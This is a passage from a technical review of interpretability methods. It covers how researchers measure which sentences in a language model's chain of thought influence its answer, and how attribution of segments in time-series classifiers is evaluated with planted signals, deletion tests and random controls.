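2. Rank the kept sentences by their average influence on later ones. Try deleting them from the lowest rank upwards, and make a deletion permanent only if both conditions still hold. Return failed candidates to the end of the queue, and stop when no further deletion works.

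Suppose the last of four sentences receives 60% of its influence from sentence 2, 30% from sentence 3 and 10% from sentence 1. With a share of 50%, the first stage keeps sentence 2. Only sentence 1 can influence sentence 2, so the search also keeps sentence 1 and drops sentence 3.

The researchers call this the activation-based variant. In the token-based variant, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the text, chooses the sentences to keep in the first stage, and ranks them for the second. The random variant skips the first stage and tries deletions in random order. The table shows how much of the opening stretch each variant retained on HARP.

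| Model | Random | Token-based | Activation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2% | 31.7% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.7% | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 41.4% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.1% | 40.7% | 28.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 24.1% | 35.3% | 26.3% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the activation-based search kept about 14 of 62 sentences. On MATH-500, it kept 18.0% to 30.8% of sentences, the least of the three variants for every model. The exception to this pattern in the table, Olmo-3 on HARP, may be an error, since the paper's appendix gives 20.1% for what appears to be the same quantity.

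Random order was only 1.7 to 4 percentage points worse in the other nine comparisons, so most of the shortening came from repeatedly testing deletions, and the gradients added a small improvement. Gemini's ranking was worse than random in all ten comparisons, which suggests that a sentence's apparent role in the argument is a poor guide to whether the model needs it.

The sufficiency test is also noisy. A set of sentences that yields the right answer 70% of the time will yield it at least four times out of five in 53% of tests. A search that tests many deletions will accept some by chance, so the final sets may be too short.

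The selection of problems also matters, because only 15% to 47% of them passed all the filters. For the smallest DeepSeek model on HARP, two thirds of the otherwise eligible chains no longer supported the answer after the sentences that gave it away were deleted.

### What the activations predict

Nikankin and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that predicts from a model's activations whether a sentence is important. Sentences that survived both stages counted as important, and those dropped in the first stage counted as removable. The probe was right about 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A sentence's activations depend only on that sentence and the text before it, so the probe could make its prediction before the model had written anything that used the sentence.

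The labels came partly from gradients, so the probe might have learned to imitate the ranking. To check this, the researchers trained probes on labels from the random variant, and accuracy was still 75% to 83%. A probe trained on one model's activations also predicted another model's labels about equally well. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model processed a sentence without the preceding text.

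Gemini reached at most 60% from the text, but it was not trained on any labels, whereas the probe was trained on thousands. A text model trained on the same labels is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the probe, which suggests that the activations contain more of the relevant information than the text does. The study left out sentences dropped in the second stage, which are probably the hardest to classify. The probe's accuracy also shows that the activations contain information about importance, but not that the model uses it.

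### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues had the model regenerate each sentence and everything after it, rather than deleting the sentence. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. For every sentence, they compared 100 continuations from just before it with 100 from just after it. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so each chain took about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if the average continuation was half a chain long.

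They compared three measures, each of which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of final answers:

- Forced-answer importance interrupts the model before and after the sentence and demands an answer at once.
- Resampling importance lets the model finish its reasoning from both points.
- Counterfactual importance does the same, but counts only continuations whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. A separate model judges similarity by comparing embeddings.

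Suppose 30% of the continuations sampled before a sentence end in "19", 90% of those sampled after it do, and all the others end in "20". The resampling importance is then 1.03.

The choice of measure changed which sentences ranked highest. Calculations ranked highest when the model had to answer immediately. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those where the model goes back to correct an earlier step, scored highest on counterfactual importance. Calculations scored lower on this measure, presumably because the plan had already made them likely.

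In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied the number of digits, five, by four, which gives the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's influence, because the model had not yet done the conversion and still answered incorrectly.

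Attention patterns inside the model partly supported these findings. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and also depended on the sentence's position in the chain.

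### When deletion and resampling disagree

Deleting a sentence but keeping the text after it tests whether the answer depends on that sentence, given the rest of the text. Resampling instead tests whether writing the sentence changed how the reasoning was likely to continue.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give the example of a model that is evaluating "(A or B) and not C" and has just written that "A or B" is true. If someone deletes that sentence and makes the model answer right away, it may get the answer wrong. But if the sentence is resampled, a strong enough model will work out the same value every time, and the final answer won't change. The sentence therefore scores zero under resampling, even though it is a necessary step in the argument.

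The plan in the base-16 problem, sentence 13, probably shows the opposite pattern. Resampling it often sends the model back towards the answer 20, but deleting it after the model has finished the conversion would probably change little, because the calculations that lead to 19 would still be there.

Bogdan and colleagues approximated deleting a sentence by blocking all attention to it and recording how the probabilities of later tokens changed. These effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the effects of resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise explains part of the disagreement, and blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

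Nikankin and colleagues tried deletion, filler text, paraphrases and averaged activations on one sentence of the reasoning at a time. In the vast majority of cases, none of these meaningfully changed the model's ability to reach the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy, so they deleted sentences in groups.

Redundancy affects resampling too, because an idea missing from one sentence can return ten sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again each time the idea reappears, and they call the number of attempts needed to keep it out its resilience. A stricter version of counterfactual importance uses only continuations in which the idea never returns. In tests where models had to decide how to act, the ordinary measure scored all kinds of sentence similarly, while the stricter one scored plans higher. However, the remaining continuations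 may be unusual if the model nearly always uses the idea.

Macar and colleagues also compared inserting handwritten sentences with inserting sentences of similar meaning that the model generated at that point. The handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 25% of cases in one scenario and 14% in another, compared with 11% and 7% for the model's own sentences. They also changed the final decision less. An edit with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter.

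### Partial replications in 2026

Du and colleagues score a step by its advantage, the change it makes to the probability of the chain's final answer. If that answer is 19 in the earlier example, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, advantage shows whether the step made the answer more or less likely, and it ignores shifts among other answers. It also avoids a weakness of counterfactual importance, which becomes very noisy when nearly all the replacement sentences mean the same as the original.

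They split the reasoning into steps at blank lines, sampled 50 continuations at every step, and counted a step as consequential if it very likely changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. In the non-thinking mode of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that can write either short or long reasoning, only about 2% of steps qualified. Two steps in one geometry solution both began by suggesting a possible error. One had no effect, while the other exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

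The kinds of step that mattered only partly match those in *Thought Anchors*. In correct solutions without long reasoning, expressions of doubt and self-checks mattered most often. With long reasoning, calculations and expressions of doubt mattered most often, although calculations had ranked low in *Thought Anchors*. The two studies used different models, step boundaries and measures, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head measure to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found that many influential sentences were plans or reflections. This supports the attention result but does not test the resampling result.

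Du and colleagues also trained language models to find consequential steps from the text. On chains that ended in a correct answer, the trained models reached only 10% to 20% of the highest score possible given the noise in the labels. Written reasoning may add little when the answer is already settled. When the prompt suggested an answer to a moral question, 15% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without the suggestion.

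### From reasoning steps to long prompts

Resampling every sentence takes too much computation for routine use, and it mixes a sentence's direct effect with its indirect effects through later sentences. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, which keeps the written chain fixed and scores how each part affects each later part. The method fits a causal model to the results of many interventions, including removals of several parts at once, which help when a chain states the same value twice.

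The same approach works for material that the model reads but did not write. A prompt of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million segments, but it may contain only 100 documents or passages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the task as scoring each unit for its contribution to a response. The simplest score, a form of occlusion, is the fall in the log-probability of the original response when one passage is removed. A passage can score low because the model already knows the fact it contains. It can also score high merely because it influenced the wording, since the score measures the probability of one exact response, not whether the answer is correct.

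As with a recording cut into fixed segments, a passage's score does not show which sentence in it mattered. Averaging hidden states creates a similar problem. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) represents a whole span by the mean of its hidden states and breaks that mean down into a small number of learned features. This method identified the main concepts in documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens more reliably than adding up features token by token. But the features describe what a document is about, and the part that changed the model's response may not be about the main topic.

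## Testing whether the right segment was found

A highlighted segment can look plausible and still have no effect on the output. Researchers test a method by hiding a known signal in artificial data, removing or restoring the highlighted segment, looking for the same pattern in other inputs, or asking experts. A wrong segment can score well on any of these tests.

### Planted signals

In a synthetic data set, the researchers choose which steps determine the class, so they know what a method should find. FreqShapes, which Queen and colleagues used to test TimeX, consists of series with spikes at regular intervals. The class depends on whether the spikes point up or down and how far apart they are. In SeqComb, the class depends on the combination of rising and falling stretches. *xaitimesynth* (2026) describes a software package for tests of this kind.

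The correct answer is a list with a 1 for every step in the planted signal and a 0 for every other step. Precision is the share of the found steps that belong to the signal, and recall is the share of the signal's steps that the method found. Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of steps in both the found segment and the signal, divided by the number in at least one of them. The table gives scores for five answers for a series of 1,000 steps with a signal in steps 401–450.

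| Found segment | Steps classified correctly | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Larger boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401–450 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 steps |
| 401–425 | 97.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 steps |
| 421–470 | 96% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 20 steps |
| 351–500 | 90% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 50 steps |
| None | 95% | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A method that marks no steps still classifies 95% of them correctly, so accuracy per step is nearly useless here. Most studies instead report the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how the steps rank. This area can be perfect even when the boundary is wrong. Suppose the signal spans steps 401–450, and a map scores its first half 0.9, its second half 0.4 and all other steps 0.3. Every signal step ranks above the rest, so the area is 1, but a user who keeps the steps above 0.5 gets only the first half of the signal.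 A threshold of 0.35 would recover all of it, but on a real recording the user wouldn't know to choose that value.

A fragmented segment can also have high overlap with the signal. If a method misses five isolated steps inside the signal, the overlap is still 0.9, although the segment it finds is in six pieces. A test of segments should therefore also report boundary errors and the number of pieces.

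### When the network uses a different cue

A planted signal shows where the information is, but the network may use only part of it. In FreqShapes, two neighbouring spikes reveal both the direction and the spacing. If a network uses only those two spikes, a map that marks only them is correct but has low recall. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, consider precision and recall potentially misleading for this reason.

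The network may also have learned something else, or almost nothing, like the LSTM with 53.4% accuracy on the early box. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* states that FreqShapes, SeqComb and LowVar were designed to guard against shortcuts. The paper treats the planted readings as the ones that change the predicted label, which is true only if the network uses them. Liu and colleagues aim to explain the model's output, not the true label, so a score against planted positions measures their goal only indirectly.

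Schlegel and Keim (2023) report in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* that their convolutional network had learned some shortcuts from public time series.

A simple check is to replace the planted signal in the test series with ordinary background. If the network still does better than chance, it uses another cue. If its accuracy falls to chance, it relies on something in the signal, though the check does not show which part.

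### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests don't require a known answer, so they also work on real data. Šimić and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Cut the series into short regions, each 2.5% of its length for example, and rank them by their average attribution score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region and record the probability the network now gives its original class.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue until half the series is gone.
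4. Start again from the intact series and replace the lowest-ranked regions first.

Let Mᵢ be the probability after i replacements in the first order and Lᵢ the probability in the second. The degradation score, in the form given by *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), is

(1/m) Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

where m is the number of replacements. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the high-ranked regions mattered more.

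An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the highest-ranked regions first. It measures whether those regions are sufficient for the prediction, while a deletion test measures whether they are necessary. In the earlier example of twelve abnormally wide heartbeats, restoring a single beat may bring back the diagnosis, even though deleting that beat doesn't change it.

Deleting the lowest-ranked regions first, as a second test, reveals bad replacement values. Suppose the probability falls to 0.2, 0.1 and 0 when the highest-ranked regions are deleted first, which would look excellent on its own. If it falls to 0.25, 0.1 and 0 when the lowest-ranked regions are deleted first, the degradation score is only 0.017, because the network is reacting to the replacement values rather than to the loss of the original ones.

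The test results also depend on the class. For example, a fault detector might classify a flat line as "no fault". Replacing regions of a healthy recording with zeros then never lowers the probability of "no fault", so every attribution method scores 0. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not explored how the characteristics of a class affect these tests.

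Šimić and colleagues refine the score by giving early replacements more weight, multiplying each difference by ((m − i + 1)/m)³, since a good method should rank the most important regions first. They also measure consistency, as the share of series with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. Their final index is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either is low. If the two have opposite signs, the index is 0. Because the index uses absolute values, a method that always ranks the regions backwards can score as well as one that ranks them correctly, so the sign of the two results is needed to tell them apart.

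### Random segments of the same length

Even a large fall in the output means little without a comparison to the effect of replacing other segments. Suppose replacing a found segment of 200 readings lowers the predicted probability by 0.35, from 0.95 to 0.60. If replacing random segments of 200 readings lowers it by 0.30 on average, most of the fall comes from the number of readings replaced.

Scattered readings are a poor control for a segment, because setting 200 isolated readings to zero can create 200 artificial spikes, while zeroing one continuous stretch creates at most two jumps. The control should also have the same number of segments as the method's result, because several gaps can remove redundant events together. If a method returns three segments of 20, 50 and 80 steps, the control should be three random segments of those lengths.

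Random segments also show how unusual the found segment's effect is. If 9 of 199 random segments lower the output at least as much as the found segment does, the found segment is among the top 10 of 200, or the top 5%.

In a heartbeat recording, most short random segments cover the quiet stretches between beats, so almost any segment with a QRS complex will outperform them. Comparing one beat with the other beats is a harder control. Methods such as SSET search for segments whose replacement causes a large fall in the output, so the segments they find will outperform random ones almost automatically. Those segments need to be tested with a different kind of replacement from the one used in the search.

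### Baselines that reverse the ranking

In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) give a clear example of a reversal. They wanted to shorten long series before training computationally demanding classifiers on them. Their synthetic series had 20,000 steps, with two short waves at random places in the first 10,000. The class depended on the sum of the waves' frequencies, as in FreqSum.

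One study trained Hydra, a fast classifier based on random filters, and cut each time series into 20 equal windows. It scored the windows with sampled Shapley values or with feature ablation, which here replaces one window at a time with a baseline. The baseline was either all zeros or the average of the classes' mean series. The study then trained three other classifiers on only the highest-scoring windows.

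| Selection | Informative steps kept | Uninformative steps kept | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, class averages | 10,000 | 0 | 88.2% |
| Feature ablation, class averages | 9,000 | 0 | 85.0% |
| Feature ablation, zeros | 6,000 | 0 | 80.1% |
| Shapley values, zeros | 3,000 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Random selection | 6,000 | 2,000 | 62.7% |

Shapley values did better than feature ablation with class averages as the baseline and worse with zeros. The advantage with class averages was a single window on one data set, so the experiment shows that the baseline can change which method wins, but it doesn't establish which is better in general. In a similar test on choosing variables, feature ablation found more of the informative variables with either baseline.

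The last two rows show why the control should match in length. Shapley values with zeros led to slightly lower accuracy than random selection, but random selection kept 8,000 steps and Shapley values only 3,000. The fact that all three chosen windows were informative is also weak evidence, because three windows drawn at random from the 20 would all be informative 10.5% of the time. The chance of randomly drawing ten informative windows, as in the perfect selection, is about 1 in 185,000.

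The replacement values used in a deletion test can also change how attribution methods rank, even when the attribution maps stay the same. In a small example from Šimić and colleagues, feature ablation ranked first of four methods when the regions were replaced with random noise, but third when they were replaced with the mean of the series. Integrated gradients moved from second to first. The best index was 0.049 with noise and 0.451 with the mean, which suggests that noise damaged the series whichever regions it replaced.

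They address this by averaging the rankings from several replacements, weighting each by the square of its best index. The ranking from replacing with the mean then counts about 84 times as much as the one from replacing with noise. This assumes that a large gap between the two deletion orders indicates a good replacement, but a replacement that happens to suit one method would also produce a large gap.

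In the full experiment, they tried 23 replacements on five data sets and five network designs, and no replacement was best in every case. On one set of fetal heartbeat recordings, zeros worked best for one convolutional network and neighbouring readings for another, although both networks were about 95% accurate. They conclude that the right replacement depends on what the network has learned, not just on the data. Even a generator that produces realistic recordings may therefore be unsuitable. Schlegel and Keim tested 16 replacements, seven of which changed a run of steps covering 10% of the series, and their results also depended heavily on which replacement they used.

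### Does the same pattern come with the same label?

Recurrence tests avoid replacements altogether. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EXCODER*, convert each series into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list and train a classifier on the tokens. Each token stands for 25 time steps. Their score, similar subsequence accuracy, measures how often a highlighted pattern comes with the same label in the training data:

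1. Find the token with the highest attribution score in a test series, and take the run of l tokens that starts there.
2. Find all training series with the same run at the same position, and count how many have the test series' label.
3. Add up the counts for all test series of a class, and divide the number with the right label by the total number of matches.
4. Average the result over the classes.

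Suppose a class has two test series. The first has 40 matches, of which 36 have the right label, and the second has 10, of which 2 do. The class scores 38/50, or 76%, so common patterns count for more than rare ones. A pattern unrelated to the class would score about 50% with two classes and 20% with five.

Hahn and colleagues tested five attribution methods on welding records, machine vibrations and heartbeats. LIME had the highest score on all three data sets, and random runs did worst in the example they plotted. But LIME did not do best in their deletion tests. For one of the networks trained on machine vibrations, removing LIME's top tokens harmed the classifier no more than removing random ones, while removing plain saliency's top tokens harmed it more. A pattern can be typical of a class without being what the network relies on. The network can also rely on a pattern that is not typical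 of the class. For example, if "good" is decisive in a negative review because "not" comes before it, a search for "good" in other reviews will mostly find positive ones.

The researchers stopped at runs of three tokens, or 75 steps, because longer runs had too few matches. Suppose each token matches in a tenth of the training series, independently of the others. The 87,000 training heartbeats would then give 8,700 matches for one token, 87 for three and fewer than one for five. With a single match, the share can only be 0 or 100%. Requiring the same position reduces the number of matches further, since a pattern that occurs one token later doesn't count. The run also starts at the top-scoring token, so it misses anything important just before it.

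### Segments marked by experts

A cardiologist can mark the part of a recording that supports a diagnosis. If an attribution map highlights the same part, the network may be using the medical evidence, or the map may simply follow the tallest waves. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) tested how much maps depend on the network by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. For most methods, the new maps lost all resemblance to the originals. Saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, still produced partly similar maps when all the weights were random, so some of their agreement with a cardiologist could come from the shape of the recording alone.

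Disagreement between a map and an expert's segment is also hard to interpret. In first-degree heart block, the interval from the start of the small wave before the QRS complex to the start of the complex is too long. An expert might mark the whole interval, but a network could measure it from its two ends. A correct map might then leave the middle blank and overlap poorly with the expert's segment. Poor overlap could also mean that the map is wrong, or that the network uses a cue with no medical meaning.

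Networks trained for the same task may use different segments. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, varying only the random starting weights. All were accurate, but the maps one method produced for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.52. Some of this variation may be error in the maps, but some may reflect real differences between the networks, in which case one expert-marked segment can't be the right explanation for all ten.

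Tests can conflict, as they did for SmoothGrad in the same study. Its maps were the most consistent, with a correlation of 0.82 between networks. Replacing the 30% of readings it ranked highest lowered the area under the ROC curve from above 0.95 to about 0.50, the largest fall of any method. But SmoothGrad was also one of the three methods whose maps stayed partly the same when the network's weights were randomized.

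In earlier work cited by Arends and colleagues, clinicians rated the helpfulness of such maps at an average of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to 3. As with the students' trust in ACD, a higher rating would not have shown that the maps were faithful to the network. A highlighted T wave is also ambiguous, because the highlight could refer to the wave's height, shape or timing.

### Comparisons of many methods

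In *Time to Focus*, an early broad benchmark, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) applied 12 attribution methods to one convolutional network design on six data sets, using 100 test series from each. In one test, they set every reading to zero, then restored the highest-scoring ones until 90% of the network's predictions matched its original ones. The table shows the share of readings that some of the methods needed.

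| Method | Heartbeats | Engine sensor | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 6% | 44% | 26% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 10% | 65% | 9% |
| Integrated gradients | 11% | 70% | 12% |
| Guided backpropagation | 13% | 33% | 11% |
| Dynamask | 18% | 50% | 61% |
| Saliency | 32% | 88% | 20% |

A different method is best in each column. On a fourth data set, where one unusual reading could determine the class, all 12 methods needed only 1% of the readings. The network probably already gave most of the right answers on an almost blank input, in which case the test could not distinguish good methods from bad ones. A random order of readings would have shown whether this was so, but the results table doesn't include one. Mercier and colleagues also measured run time and stability, and no method did best on every measure.

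Newer studies have better controls. Šimić and colleagues use random scores as a baseline, and in one test on engine data, LIME and a version of KernelSHAP did no better than that baseline. Feature ablation did best, but a deletion test favors it because it computes its scores by much the same operation. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* measures how much a deletion lowers the accuracy of several independent "referee" classifiers. Like the retraining tests of TIME and TimeSliver, this method shows only which parts of a series are informative.

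None of these studies compares methods for finding segments on equal terms. They mostly rank single steps. *TimeSliver* includes LIMESegment among the methods it compares, but only for series with one variable and fewer than 500 steps, and scores it step by step like the rest. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of cutting a series, but always with sampled Shapley values. The tests of CoLaX against ShapeX come closer, but CoLaX's developers ran them and also scored steps instead of boundaries. A fair comparison would give every method the same trained network and the same number of model runs, and limit them all to the same number and total length of segments.

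### Checking a reported result

- Check that the network was accurate, and that it failed when the planted signal was missing.
- Look for overlap and boundary errors. A high score for single steps can hide a segment of the wrong length.
- Compare the effect of the found segment with that of random segments of the same length and number.
- See whether the ranking of methods holds with a second kind of replacement, preferably one that none of the methods used to compute its scores.
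- If the evidence is a recurring pattern or an expert's marks, look for a separate test that changes the segment and runs the original network again.
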